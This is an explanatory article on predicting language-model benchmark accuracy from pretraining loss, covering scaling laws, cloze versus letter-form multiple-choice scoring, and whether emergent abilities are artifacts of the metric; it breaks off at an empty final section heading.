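# Can benchmark accuracy be predicted from pretraining loss? The evidence, and the role of cloze-style cross-entropy scoring

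## Pretraining loss, benchmark accuracy and what it means to predict one from the other

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of it. Developers train the model on enormous collections of text and track its pretraining loss, which measures how poorly it predicts that text. The loss falls smoothly as developers add parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), text and computing power, so a short formula fitted to small models gives a good estimate of the loss of larger ones.

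A user can learn little about what a model can do from its loss, so people test it on benchmarks, fixed sets of questions or exercises with known answers, and measure the share it gets right. As models grow, this accuracy changes less regularly than loss. It rises steadily on some benchmarks, stays at the level of guessing and then jumps on others (researchers call abilities that appear this way emergent), and follows no clear trend on a few. Researchers disagree about when loss predicts accuracy.

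### Tokens, cross-entropy and perplexity

The pieces of text, called tokens, are words, parts of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary, often with tens of thousands of entries. During pretraining, the model repeatedly predicts the next token from the ones before it, across the whole text collection. As Jurafsky and Martin (2026) explain in *Speech and Language Processing*, nobody has to label the text because it already contains the right answers.

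The penalty for one prediction is its cross-entropy, which here is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If the model gave it 0.25, the penalty is −ln 0.25 = 1.39 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), or 2 bits with logarithms to base 2. A probability of 1 gives a penalty of 0, and a probability of 0.01 gives a penalty of 4.6 nats. The loss is the average penalty over all tokens.

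Many papers report perplexity instead, which is *e* raised to the loss in nats, so either number can be computed from the other. A loss of 1.39 nats corresponds to a perplexity of 4, which a model would get if it always spread its probability evenly over four tokens, including the correct one.

Different token probabilities can give the same average loss. Two tokens with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.125 have losses of 1 bit and 3 bits, which average to 2 bits, the same as for two tokens at 0.25. Jurafsky and Martin also warn that perplexity depends heavily on how the tokenizer cuts text into tokens. Longer tokens mean fewer but harder predictions, so researchers who compare models with different tokenizers often divide the total loss in bits by the length of the text in bytes, which gives bits per byte.

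### Compute and the scaling law for loss

Training compute is the number of elementary arithmetic operations that a training run takes. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, derived the usual shortcut. To process one token, the model uses each of its N parameters in about one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2N operations. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters, costs about twice as much again. That comes to 6N per token, and for D training tokens the compute is

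C ≈ 6 × N × D.

The shortcut omits some operations whose number grows with context length. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) counted operations more fully for six models with between 73 million and 6.8 billion parameters. Their count differed from the shortcut's estimate by at most about 10%, and by less than 1% for the largest model. Training their model Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens took roughly 5.9 × 10²³ operations by the shortcut.

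Kaplan and colleagues showed that loss falls as a power law in parameters, data and compute, with some trends holding over more than seven orders of magnitude. Hoffmann and colleagues then trained over 400 models and fitted a formula that combines parameters and data, still the most widely used form according to Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

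L is the loss in nats per token. E is the loss that would remain even for an ideal predictor, because text is not fully predictable; its fitted value is 1.69. A/N^α is the loss added by having only N parameters, with A = 406.4 and α = 0.34. B/D^β is the loss added by training on only D tokens, with B = 410.7 and β = 0.28. Doubling the parameters multiplies the first of these added losses by 0.79 and does not change the second, so a developer who increases only parameters or only tokens soon gets little further reduction in loss.

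With these values, the formula gives a loss of 3.69 for a model with 70 million parameters trained on 1.4 billion tokens, and the two penalties account for 2.0 of that. For Chinchilla, it gives a loss of 1.94, of which the penalties account for 0.25.

That shift makes such a law much easier to fit than to extrapolate. At small sizes the penalties dominate, so small runs constrain E only loosely, while at large sizes E makes up most of the predicted loss. Lourie and colleagues fitted the law to several independent samples of 128 runs, all with models of 4 to 34 million parameters. The fitted curves agreed near the data but diverged beyond it, and the estimates of E varied greatly. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports the same problem with the original Hoffmann data. The law fits the full set of runs well, but when it is fitted to runs with less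 compute and used to predict held-out runs with more, its error grows with the gap in compute. Hoffmann and colleagues had also noticed a slight bend in their results, which made projections from very small models differ from projections from larger ones.

*What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) notes that it is still unclear why cross-entropy follows a power law. The law is an empirical regularity, so confidence in it beyond the measured range depends on how well it has held so far.

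The regularity also depends on careful tuning. Lourie and colleagues varied how many combinations of training settings, such as the learning rate, they tried at each model size. With 4 combinations they could see no scaling law, and they needed 256 to find an accurate one. A forecast from small models may therefore be wrong because those models were badly tuned.

### Benchmarks, chance level and base models

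MMLU, a widely used benchmark, has 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from medicine to law. Each question has four options, so its chance level, the accuracy expected from random guessing, is 25%. Chance levels differ between benchmarks. *OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024), a proposed standard for such tests, lists benchmarks with between two and five options per question. PIQA, which tests everyday physical sense, has two options and a chance level of 50%, while CommonsenseQA has five and a chance level of 20%.

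A raw accuracy is hard to interpret without the chance level. A common correction subtracts the chance level b from the accuracy y, divides by 1 − b and sets negative results to zero. *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (Qian, Samuel and colleagues, 2026) includes it among the options it compares. With this correction, an accuracy of 62.5% becomes 0.5 on a four-option test but 0.25 on a two-option test. Scores near chance also make forecasting harder. If every small model scores about 25% on a four-option benchmark, a line fitted to their accuracies is flat, and the accuracies contain almost no information about where improvement will start.

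Forecasts from pretraining loss mostly concern base models, which have not yet gone through the later training that turns them into chat assistants. A chat model can be asked a question directly, but a base model only continues text and may follow a question with another question. Testers therefore usually put a few solved examples, often five, before the question and compare the probabilities that the model assigns to the listed answers. *Global PIQA* (2025), a benchmark of everyday knowledge in over 100 languages, ranks answers by probability for base models and asks instruction-tuned models to write out an answer. Testers can compare the probabilities of the full answer texts (cloze form) or of just the letters A to D (letter form), and the choice affects the score.

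Most of this work uses multiple-choice tests because, as Gu and colleagues note, tests that require the model to write code, solve mathematics problems or produce free text give less useful signal early in training and for small base models generally.

### Three losses that are easy to confuse

Papers often use "loss" for quantities measured on different kinds of text. Pretraining loss is the average cross-entropy per token on text like the training text. Hoffmann and colleagues could measure it during training because their models saw hardly any text twice, so nearly every batch was new to the model.

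Validation loss is the same average on a fixed collection that the model has not trained on, which may be a different kind of text. Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, trained models on three different web collections and measured all of them on held-out text from one, C4. Training loss and validation loss usually move together. When Kaplan and colleagues trained models on web pages linked from Reddit and tested them on books and Wikipedia, the loss on those texts fell in parallel with the loss on the web pages, with a roughly constant offset. But for models trained on filtered English text, Gadre and colleagues' predictions of the loss on computer code were often well off, though their predictions for German held up.

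Task loss is the cross-entropy on the correct answers of one benchmark, given the questions, so it covers far less text than pretraining loss. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, stress that the quantity behind each answer's score is specific to one question and is not an average over a corpus. When a model is asked who wrote *The Origin of Species*, for example, the score depends on only a token or two, "Charles" and then "Darwin".

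The average loss over all text may not reflect changes in the loss on such tokens. Suppose that 5 tokens in every 1,000 depend on knowledge that a benchmark tests, and that the loss on those tokens drops from 3 nats to 1. The probability of the right token rises from 5% to 37%, which could turn a useless model into a useful one, but the average loss drops by only 0.01 nats. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that changing just the random seed, the arbitrary starting point of a training run, shifted their loss by about 0.02. The average can also fall without any gain on the tokens that depend on the tested knowledge, if a model gets better at stock phrases and page layouts.

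Real models with similar losses can have quite different benchmark scores. Chinchilla and DeepMind's earlier model Gopher used about the same compute, but Gopher had more parameters (280 billion) and fewer training tokens (300 billion). The Hoffmann formula gives a loss of 1.99 for Gopher and 1.94 for Chinchilla. On MMLU, Chinchilla scored 67.5%, more than 7 points above Gopher.

The average loss is still useful, because the same training improves common and rare tokens together. Lourie and colleagues assume that models with equal pretraining loss have equal capabilities if the training data stay fixed. They checked this on several benchmarks for two model designs, and the points for both fell on one curve. The assumption fails when the data change. Even with the same data, knowing that two models with equal loss will score alike is not enough to predict their scores.

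### What counts as a prediction

Predicting accuracy from loss requires fitting a curve on small models only and testing it on a larger model that played no part in the fit. It also requires stating the error and how many times more compute the larger model took than the models used in the fit. A plot of accuracy against loss for models that already exist only describes those models, even if the points lie close to a curve. Anyone who tries five formulas and keeps the one that best matches the large model has in effect fitted to that model. To guard against this, Lourie and colleagues fitted their laws on models of 4 to 34 million parameters, compared methods on models of 67 to 134 million, and kept a 268-million-parameter model for the final test.

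Gadre and colleagues meet the standard for both loss and accuracy. They fitted a law for validation loss to five small training runs, the largest with 411 million parameters. The law predicted the loss of a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on 900 billion tokens with an error of 0.7%, though that model used about 300 times as much compute as the runs in the fit. To predict benchmark results, they had to add a larger run to the fit, which reduced the ratio to about 20. They then predicted a 6.9-billion-parameter model's average error rate over 17 tasks. When the fit and the test used the same training dataset, the prediction was within 0.05% of the actual value for one of the three datasets and within 3% for the worst.

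This result is good, but it applies to an average over 17 selected tasks. These were tasks on which a model with 154 million parameters had scored at least 10 points above chance, which excluded MMLU. Predictions for single tasks were much worse. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the sensible continuation of a short description, the predicted error rate was off by 26% to 82%, depending on the training dataset.

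How much such misses matter depends on what the forecast is used for. Developers use the loss law to divide a compute budget between parameters and data, and mistakes there are expensive. Under the fit by Kaplan and colleagues, ten times the compute should go to a model 5.5 times as large, trained on 1.8 times as many tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that both should grow about equally, roughly 3.2-fold each, and that the large models of the day had trained on far too little text. Developers also use small models to choose training data. Qian and colleagues describe how they train one on each candidate dataset and keep the dataset whose model scores best, which only requires the forecast to rank the datasets correctly.

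Schaeffer and colleagues point out that economists and governments want a measure other than loss, because loss is hard to translate into effects on jobs or risks to the public. OpenAI has also given a safety reason, that knowing a model's capabilities before training would help with decisions about alignment and deployment. Such a prediction has to concern a particular ability in a model larger than any yet trained, and the small models available to fit it may all still perform at chance on that ability.

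## How one multiple-choice question is scored in cloze form and in letter form

Whether a small model performs at chance depends partly on how the tester turns its probabilities into an answer. For example, an invented science question asks what a plant turns into sugar during photosynthesis and offers four options: "sunlight", "carbon dioxide and water", "oxygen and nitrogen" and "minerals from the soil". The correct answer is "carbon dioxide and water". "Sunlight" is the tempting wrong answer because sunlight powers the process. It is also a short, common word, which gives it an advantage unrelated to the question.

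### Three prompts for one question

A tester can give a base model the question in three forms. The table follows Qian and colleagues' templates, with a slash marking each new line.

| Form | Prompt | Texts the tester scores |
|---|---|---|
| Cloze | Question: What does a plant turn into sugar during photosynthesis? / Answer: | the four full answer texts |
| Letter | Question: What does a plant turn into sugar during photosynthesis? / A: sunlight / B: carbon dioxide and water / C: oxygen and nitrogen / D: minerals from the soil / Answer: | A, B, C, D |
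| Hybrid | Question: What does a plant turn into sugar during photosynthesis? / - sunlight / - carbon dioxide and water / - oxygen and nitrogen / - minerals from the soil / Answer: | the four full answer texts |

None of these forms requires the model to write anything. In cloze form, the tester appends one answer to the prompt, records the probability the model gave each of the answer's tokens, and repeats this for every answer. The other options never appear in the prompt, so their order cannot matter. In letter form, the model predicts only one token, but it must use the list of options to match each letter to its answer. The hybrid form lists the options without letters.

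### From probabilities to a score

In cloze form, every scoring rule starts from the summed log-likelihood of an answer *a*, which adds up the log-probabilities of its tokens t₁ to tₙ after the prompt *q*:

ℓ(a) = ln P(t₁ | q) + ln P(t₂ | q, t₁) + … + ln P(tₙ | q, t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

The sum is negative, and likelier texts have sums closer to zero. All the numbers in this table are invented.

| Answer | Characters | ℓ in nats | ℓ per character | ℓ after "Answer:" alone | Gain from the question |
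|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| carbon dioxide and water (correct) | 24 | −12 | −0.50 | −20 | +8 |
| sunlight | 8 | −8 | −1.00 | −11 | +3 |
| oxygen and nitrogen | 19 | −15 | −0.79 | −19 | +4 |
| minerals from the soil | 22 | −14 | −0.64 | −18 | +4 |

Under the raw sum, "sunlight" has the highest score and the model gets the question wrong. Each additional token lowers the sum, so this rule favors short answers.

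A common correction divides the sum by the number of characters, ℓ(a) / characters(a). "Carbon dioxide and water" then has the higher score, −0.50 against −1.00, so the model gets the question right with the same probabilities. Dividing by bytes gives the same result here, because a plain English letter is one byte. The counts differ for text such as "CO₂", which has three characters but five bytes.

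Another correction subtracts the log-likelihood that the answer has without the question:

PMI(a) = ℓ(a) − ln P(a | "Answer:")

PMI stands for pointwise mutual information. In the example, the question makes "carbon dioxide and water" about 3,000 times (e⁸) more likely than it would be without the question, and "sunlight" about 20 times (e³) more likely, so the correct answer again scores highest.

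Accuracy is the share of questions on which the correct answer has the highest score under the chosen rule. On a single question it can only be 0 or 1.

Task loss uses the correct answer alone. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Scaling Laws*, define it in bits per byte and average it over the questions of a benchmark. For one question,

task loss = −ℓ(correct answer) / (ln 2 × bytes in the correct answer)

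which gives 12 / (0.693 × 24) = 0.72 bits per byte in the example. The three wrong answers do not enter the formula.

Choice probability brings them back in. It rescales the scores s₁ to s₄ of the options so that they sum to one:

p(aᵢ) = exp(sᵢ) / [exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + exp(s₃) + exp(s₄)]

If the scores are the raw sums, the correct answer gets 1.8% and "sunlight" gets 98%. If they are the per-character scores, the correct answer ranks first with 31%, only slightly above the 25% it would get from an even split, because dividing by length shrinks all the differences. Choice probabilities from different scoring rules are therefore not comparable.

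The Brier score measures how far the choice probabilities are from the right answer:

Brier score = (1 − p(correct))² + the sum of p(wrong)² over the wrong answers

The Brier score ranges from 0, when all the probability is on the correct answer, to 2, when it is all on one wrong answer. Equal probabilities on four options score 0.75. In the example, the score is 1.92 with raw sums and 0.64 with per-character scores.

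"The probability of the correct choice" can mean different things in different papers. Truong and colleagues use the phrase for the answer's probability, normalized by its length but not rescaled over the options. Qian and colleagues call a similar quantity "answer probability." Their per-character rule gives exp(−0.50) = 0.61 in the example, which is also 2 to the power −0.72. On a single question in plain English, answer probability therefore contains the same information as task loss.

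### A better model with the same accuracy

Suppose that a somewhat larger model raises the log-likelihood of the correct answer from −12 to −10 and leaves the other three unchanged.

| Measure | At −12 | At −10 |
|---|---|---|
| Task loss, bits per byte | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| Accuracy, raw sum | 0 | 0 |
| Accuracy, per character | 1 | 1 |
| Choice probability, raw sum | 1.8% | 11.9% |
| Choice probability, per character | 31% | 33% |
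| Brier score, raw sum | 1.92 | 1.55 |
| Brier score, per character | 0.64 | 0.61 |

The correct answer is now seven times as likely, but accuracy has not changed under either rule. Under the raw sum, accuracy will stay at 0 until the correct answer's score rises above −8, then jump to 1. Across a whole benchmark, questions switch at different points, which smooths the curve somewhat. But if most questions are still far from switching, accuracy barely changes while task loss falls steadily.

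Task loss can also improve while the model still gets the question wrong, if the probability of "sunlight" rises faster than that of the correct answer. A forecast of task loss is therefore only part of a forecast of accuracy.

### Why the loss on the answer text moves early

Task loss in cloze form is calculated the same way as pretraining loss, but only over the correct answers and in a different unit. This makes it the benchmark measure closest to what training optimizes. For example, web pages and textbooks contain passages in which "carbon dioxide and water" follows a mention of photosynthesis, and training on them raises the probability of those tokens in similar contexts.

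Letter form also requires the model to connect each option with its label, an ability that Robinson, Rytting and Wingate (2022) call symbol binding in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering*. They gave OpenAI's GPT-3 a question with the options pizza, lollipop and French beans, in that order, and its most likely answer was A. When they swapped pizza and French beans, its most likely answer was still A, now the label for French beans.

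A model without this skill gives each letter a probability that does not depend on the content of the options. If it gives each of the four letters a probability of 1/4, its loss on the correct letter is ln 4 ≈ 1.39 nats. That loss stays the same however much biology the model learns, although the cloze loss on the same question can fall as it learns.

Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) report in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* that GPT-NeoX-20B, a base model with 20 billion parameters, scored 72.4% in cloze form on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. In letter form it scored 26.5%, about chance. They concluded from the model's outputs that it was failing to follow the format. They write that if letter form had been standard when they tested the model, they might have concluded that its training data were worthless and used a lot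 of computing time looking for the fault.

Qian and colleagues tested the point more systematically on 26 models with 2 billion parameters each. They compared pairs of scoring setups that differed in a single choice, looking for results that rose steadily during training, were clearly above chance and ranked the models consistently from one checkpoint to the next. Cloze form did better in 76% of its comparisons and letter form in 20%. Answer probability did better in 93% and accuracy in only 6%.

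The gaps narrowed in three larger models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Cloze form won 61% and letter form 38%, and accuracy rose to 37%. Qian and colleagues treat this shift as suggestive because it rests on three models, and they could compare the forms only in Finnish and Norwegian. The result is clear for small models, which are the ones forecasters have to work with.

A model can learn to give the letter of the correct answer without reliably learning to assign that answer's text a higher probability than the other options. *Punching Above Their Weight* (2026) describes very small models that were trained to output the correct answer's label, and then did so more accurately than they ranked the answer texts by probability.

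### Competing wordings, length and missing options

In cloze form, a correct option can score low because the model also gives probability to other correct ways to phrase the answer. Letter form avoids this problem. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a question about what a person should use to submerge himself in water, with the options a coffee cup, a whirlpool bath, a cup and a puddle. "Whirlpool bath" is the correct option, but a model may put most of its probability on "bathtub", which would also be correct but is not on the list.

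In the photosynthesis example, "water and carbon dioxide" and "CO₂ and water" would be as good as the listed answer. If the model split its probability evenly among four such wordings, including the listed one, the listed answer's log-probability would fall by ln 4 = 1.39 nats. That would add 0.08 bits per byte to the task loss, or about two-thirds of the improvement from −12 to −10.

Real differences can be larger. When Holtzman and colleagues asked GPT-3 why a bar had closed, "it was 3 AM" had a log-likelihood of about −16 and "it was 3:30AM" about −20. A constant penalty of this kind would do little harm to a forecast, since it would raise the whole loss curve without changing its slope, but a penalty that changed as models grew, or from one training dataset to another, would distort it.

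Holtzman and colleagues proposed a version of PMI as a remedy. To estimate the answer's probability without the question, they replace the question with a short cue that suits the task, such as "because" for questions about causes. With the largest GPT-3 model, this raised accuracy on the science benchmark OpenBookQA from 33.2% under the raw sum to 58.0%. On ARC-Easy the raw sum did better, at 73.5% against 63.3% for PMI. On HellaSwag the best rule was the average log-likelihood per token, at 77.2% against 53.5% for PMI. Holtzman and colleagues suggest that HellaSwag's wrong endings are often odd text in themselves, which is a useful clue that PMI removes from the score.

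Holtzman and colleagues also tried to show that competition between wordings was the main reason for PMI's gains. They reversed the items in a test of cause and effect, so that the model scored one fixed sentence after each of two possible beginnings. Wordings cannot compete when there is only one text to score, so if competition had been holding the raw sum back, the raw sum should have done better on the reversed items. It improved for only four of the eight GPT-2 and GPT-3 sizes. For the largest, it fell from 85.2% to 83.6%, while PMI had reached 89.2% on the original items. They attribute PMI's higher scores on the original items to the more natural phrasing of those items. Competition between wordings certainly occurs, but this experiment does not establish it as the main cause of PMI's gains.

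Putting more probability on the listed answers does not reliably improve accuracy either, according to a later study, *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023). Its footnotes also include the caveat that a PMI score is not a proper probability. Turning it into one would require a sum over all possible texts.

Answer length can bias the score under every rule. The raw sum favors short answers, as the example showed, but dividing by the number of characters can favor long answers with predictable endings. Suppose that "carbon" accounts for 9 of the 12 nats for "carbon dioxide and water", and the other three words account for the remaining 3. "Carbon" alone would score −1.5 per character. The predictable words after it raise the average to −0.5, although they add little evidence that the model knows the answer.

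Dividing by the number of tokens, the older custom, makes the score depend on the tokenizer. If a tokenizer splits the correct answer into four tokens and keeps "sunlight" whole, the scores are −3 and −8, and the correct answer wins. If another tokenizer splits "sunlight" into three tokens and the total probabilities stay the same, "sunlight" scores −2.7 and wins. *Punching Above Their Weight* found that dividing by characters often worked better than dividing by tokens on HellaSwag and PIQA, though not for every model it trained.

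Gu and colleagues compared the rules on 15 models and chose one for each benchmark. They used PMI only where they saw a strong reason to, because it requires extra computation. A forecaster has to use the same rule for every model size on a curve, since otherwise changes in the score could come from the rule as well as the model.

Some questions make no sense without their options, including many that begin "Which of the following". Similarly, a model cannot sensibly judge "none of the above" or "all of the above" without seeing the other options. For such questions, a falling task loss may mean only that the model has become better at predicting a stock phrase.

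### From GPT-3 to today's evaluation software

Brown and colleagues (2020) set the pattern for this kind of testing in OpenAI's GPT-3 paper. They normally scored each answer text separately, averaging the log-likelihood over its tokens. For ARC, OpenBookQA and RACE, they used a rule similar to PMI. Biderman and colleagues note that the GPT-3 team described the method in detail only in an appendix, and that other researchers later added adjustments that became customary without much documentation.

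When Robinson and colleagues reviewed the field in 2022, nearly every paper on a large language model used cloze form. The exceptions they found included DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla papers, which used letter form for a few benchmarks, such as MMLU. Chinchilla's 67.5% on MMLU is therefore a letter-form score.

Robinson and colleagues argued that cloze scoring made models look worse than they were. In cloze form, awkward wording lowers the score of a correct answer, and the model cannot compare the options. Cloze form also takes more compute, because a question with four options requires four passes through the model, or eight with PMI, while letter form requires one.

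They tested the argument on Codex, a version of GPT-3 trained further on code. On 20 datasets, with solved examples in the prompt, letter form beat cloze form by 9.7 percentage points on average, even though they scored cloze form with whichever length correction worked best on each test set. When they randomly changed the capitalization of the answers, cloze accuracy fell by 12.4 points and letter accuracy by 1.3.

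GPT-3, by contrast, did better in cloze form on OpenBookQA, scoring 57.4% with the PMI-like rule against 41.4% in letter form. Codex scored 65.6% in cloze form and 83.0% in letter form. Both models have the same origin, so the advantage of letter form came with Codex's further training. The result therefore has limited bearing on forecasts about base models.

Much of this testing now runs on the Language Model Evaluation Harness, which Biderman and colleagues maintain. It supports both forms and reports a score named "acc_norm", which is cloze accuracy corrected for length. Using the same software has not been enough to make published scores comparable. Biderman and colleagues tested five base models on ARC-Challenge, the harder set of the same science questions. Llama-2-7B scored 43.5% and Falcon-7B 40.2% in cloze form, compared with 42.8% and 25.9% in letter form. Biderman and colleagues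 believe that the developers of several well-known models reported letter-form scores on ARC without saying so, which confused people who tried to reproduce them.

*The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026), a test of university-level mathematics, illustrates how scoring now depends on access to a model's probabilities. For models with public weights, it uses the Harness to rank three answer texts by length-corrected log-likelihood. It asks closed models for a written answer instead, because their probabilities are not accessible. Outsiders therefore cannot compute task loss for many commercial models, even though it might be useful for forecasting.

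### Which form suits which benchmark

In *Models Know Models Best*, Lee, Jung and colleagues (2026) compared the two forms on 22 models from the Qwen, Llama and Mistral families. The table shows the models' average accuracies without solved examples in the prompt.

| Benchmark | Letter form | Cloze form |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 89.1% | 62.6% |
| ARC-Challenge | 77.8% | 41.5% |
| MMLU | 63.6% | 40.1% |
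| OpenBookQA | 73.5% | 43.9% |
| CommonsenseQA | 69.4% | 39.7% |
| HellaSwag | 34.4% | 70.8% |
| PIQA | 60.3% | 78.0% |
| WinoGrande | 58.1% | 65.6% |

Letter form suits exam questions, and cloze form suits tests in which the model continues or completes a text. A forecaster who tested small models on ARC-Challenge in cloze form and a large one in letter form could mistake a 36-point difference between the forms for an effect of model size.

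Part of the gap may come from the exact prompts. In Lee and colleagues' MMLU example, the letter prompt ends with "Answer:" but the cloze prompt ends with the question itself, which gives a base model less of a cue to answer. Solved examples narrowed the gaps, but the weaker form often still scored lower even with ten of them.

The pattern for whole benchmarks does not hold for single questions. Lee and colleagues wrote rules for choosing a form, such as using cloze form only where an option completes the question as a coherent sentence, and trained a small classifier to apply them. On OpenBookQA, all 22 models scored lower, by 17 points on average, when the classifier chose the form than when they used their better form for every question.

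A classifier trained on the models' own results did much better, raising PIQA scores by 7 points on average. This gain is open to doubt because Lee and colleagues list the index of the answer among the classifier's inputs. If this is the index of the correct answer, the classifier could learn to choose letter form whenever the answer is A and the model tends to output A. That would also help explain why, on WinoGrande, a Qwen model with 0.6 billion parameters reached 81.2% with the classifier while one with 8 billion reached only 71.3%.

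A forecaster also needs to know whether the two forms detect the same changes in a model. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) studied this for quantization, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to save memory. The researchers scored eight models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters in both forms, on the same questions, before and after quantization.

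The measured effect of quantization mostly differed between the two forms. Over 64 comparisons, the changes in cloze accuracy and letter accuracy had a correlation of 0.10, though it could have reached about 0.77 if random noise were the only source of difference. At least one form showed a statistically significant change in 18 of the comparisons, and the two forms changed in the same direction in only 10 of those. For one model on HaluEval, a test of choosing between a true and a made-up answer, cloze accuracy rose by 9.8 points when scores were divided by the number of tokens and by a statistically insignificant 0.8 points when the raw sum was used, while letter accuracy fell by 13.6 points.

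Some of the disagreement comes from models choosing answers by their position. HaluEval lists the correct answer first, and the smallest model scored 97.5% on it in letter form. When Abbas and colleagues reversed the options, the same model scored 0.5%. In cloze form, where order cannot matter, it scored 47.6%, close to chance (50%). Position does not explain all of the disagreement, because the correlation with the cloze changes was only 0.13 even after they averaged the letter scores over orders that put every option in every place.

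These models were instruction-tuned, and quantization changes a model differently than further pretraining does, so the figures do not apply directly to forecasts. The model sizes are more comparable, since researchers often fit their curves to models with fewer than two billion parameters. In that range, a letter-form score can mostly reflect which answer position a model favors.

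## GPT-3 arithmetic and BIG-Bench: are sudden abilities produced by the metric?

If a scoring rule can keep accuracy flat while a model improves, it may also cause accuracy to jump later. Researchers have argued about this since 2022, mostly over arithmetic problems and BIG-Bench, a collection of tasks.

### The curves behind the word "emergent"

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) defined an emergent ability as one that small models lack and large models have. They added that nobody could have predicted such an ability by extrapolating from the small models.

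Many of their examples came from BIG-Bench, for which 450 researchers compiled 204 tasks, according to Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* One task covers three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication. GPT-3 models scored close to zero on it over several orders of magnitude of compute, then did clearly better at 13 billion parameters (about 2 × 10²² operations). Google's LaMDA models improved sharply at 68 billion parameters (about 10²³ operations).

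Accuracy on MMLU followed a similar curve. GPT-3, Gopher and Chinchilla models trained with about 10²² operations or fewer did no better than guessing, while the largest, trained with 3 to 5 × 10²³, did much better. But the Gopher and Chinchilla families had no models between 7 billion parameters and their largest, which used over 40 times as much compute, so accuracy could have risen steadily across that gap. Both families were also scored on answer letters, so part of the rise may come from models learning to match letters to options.

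Even experts can misread a flat curve. GPT-3 scored at chance on Word in Context, which tests whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and its developers suspected that the architecture or training objective was the cause. Google's PaLM, a model of the same general type with 540 billion parameters, later scored above chance.

Wei and colleagues also checked whether small models were improving in ways the metric did not measure. They computed the cross-entropy loss of the correct answers on six emergent BIG-Bench tasks, three with written answers and three with multiple choice. On all six, the loss fell as LaMDA models grew to 27 billion parameters, although their scores stayed close to random.

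They still considered the tasks emergent, because they could not predict from the loss where accuracy would start to rise sharply. On the tasks with written answers, the loss curve bent sharply at about the model size where scores rose. On the multiple-choice tasks, the log-probabilities of correct and wrong answers separated at about that size. *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (2022) describes the same separation on six BIG-Bench tasks with sudden gains.

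### How a smooth loss can give a sudden score

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, proposed that many of the jumps come from the metric. Suppose that the average loss on the tokens of the correct answer falls as a power law in the number of parameters N:

loss(N) = (c/N)^a

Here c and a are positive constants. Unlike the Hoffmann formula, this one has no floor E, which suits arithmetic because the question fully determines the answer. The argument depends only on the loss falling smoothly, not on the exact form of the formula.

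The loss on a token is −ln p, where p is the probability of the correct token. It follows that

p = exp(−loss(N))

and p rises smoothly toward 1 as the model grows. If an answer has L tokens and the model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others, then

accuracy ≈ p^L = exp(−L × loss(N))

For a five-token answer, a token probability of p = 0.5 gives an accuracy of 3%, and p = 0.9 gives 59%. Accuracy grows about nineteenfold while the token probability less than doubles.

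Token edit distance changes more evenly. It counts the tokens that one would have to add, delete or replace to turn the model's answer into the correct one, so it is roughly the expected number of wrong tokens:

edit distance ≈ L × (1 − p)

It falls from 2.5 to 0.5 in the same example. The next table shows an invented model family whose loss halves with every tenfold increase in parameters.

| Parameters | Loss per token, nats | p | Accuracy on 5 tokens | Edit distance |
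|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 1.6 | 20% | 0.03% | 4.0 |
| 1 billion | 0.8 | 45% | 1.8% | 2.8 |
| 10 billion | 0.4 | 67% | 14% | 1.6 |
| 100 billion | 0.2 | 82% | 37% | 0.9 |
| 1 trillion | 0.1 | 90% | 61% | 0.5 |

The number of questions on the test also matters. On a test with 100 questions, the smallest model would almost certainly score zero, and the next smallest would score zero about one time in six. Schaeffer and colleagues call the smallest difference a test can register its resolution, which is one divided by the number of questions. At low resolution, a model with a low but nonzero success rate looks the same as one that cannot do the task at all.

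Under this power law, longer answers shift the accuracy curve toward larger models without making it steeper on the usual logarithmic axis. In the example, the five-token curve is the one-token curve shifted to models about 210 times as large. A tenfold increase in size halves the loss, which raises accuracy from y² to y, a gain of at most 25 percentage points whatever the length of the answer. Accuracy on longer answers appears to rise more suddenly because more of the small models fall on the flat start of the curve.

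A steeper jump in accuracy requires a loss that falls faster. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) cites accuracies of 1%, 8% and 80% on three-digit addition for models with 6, 13 and 175 billion parameters. If all the sums were equally hard, the total loss on the answer would be minus the logarithm of accuracy, or 4.6, 2.5 and 0.2 nats. These values lie roughly on one power law in parameter count, with an exponent of 0.8 to 0.9, so the jump requires no break in the trend. But the exponent for parameters in the Hoffmann formula was only 0.34. On this rough calculation, the loss on sums fell much faster than the loss on text in general, which a forecaster could not have known from the pretraining loss alone.

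Multiple choice needs a different explanation, because the model can pick an option without producing a long answer. Here the jump comes from scoring each question as either right or wrong, as in the photosynthesis example. With two options, a probability of 0.48 on the correct one scores 0 and a probability of 0.52 scores 1, but the squared distance from 1 only falls from 0.27 to 0.23. For a whole benchmark to jump, many questions must switch at about the same model size. The power law for the correct answer does not imply that they will, partly because the probabilities of the wrong answers also change.

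### The tests on GPT-3, BIG-Bench and vision models

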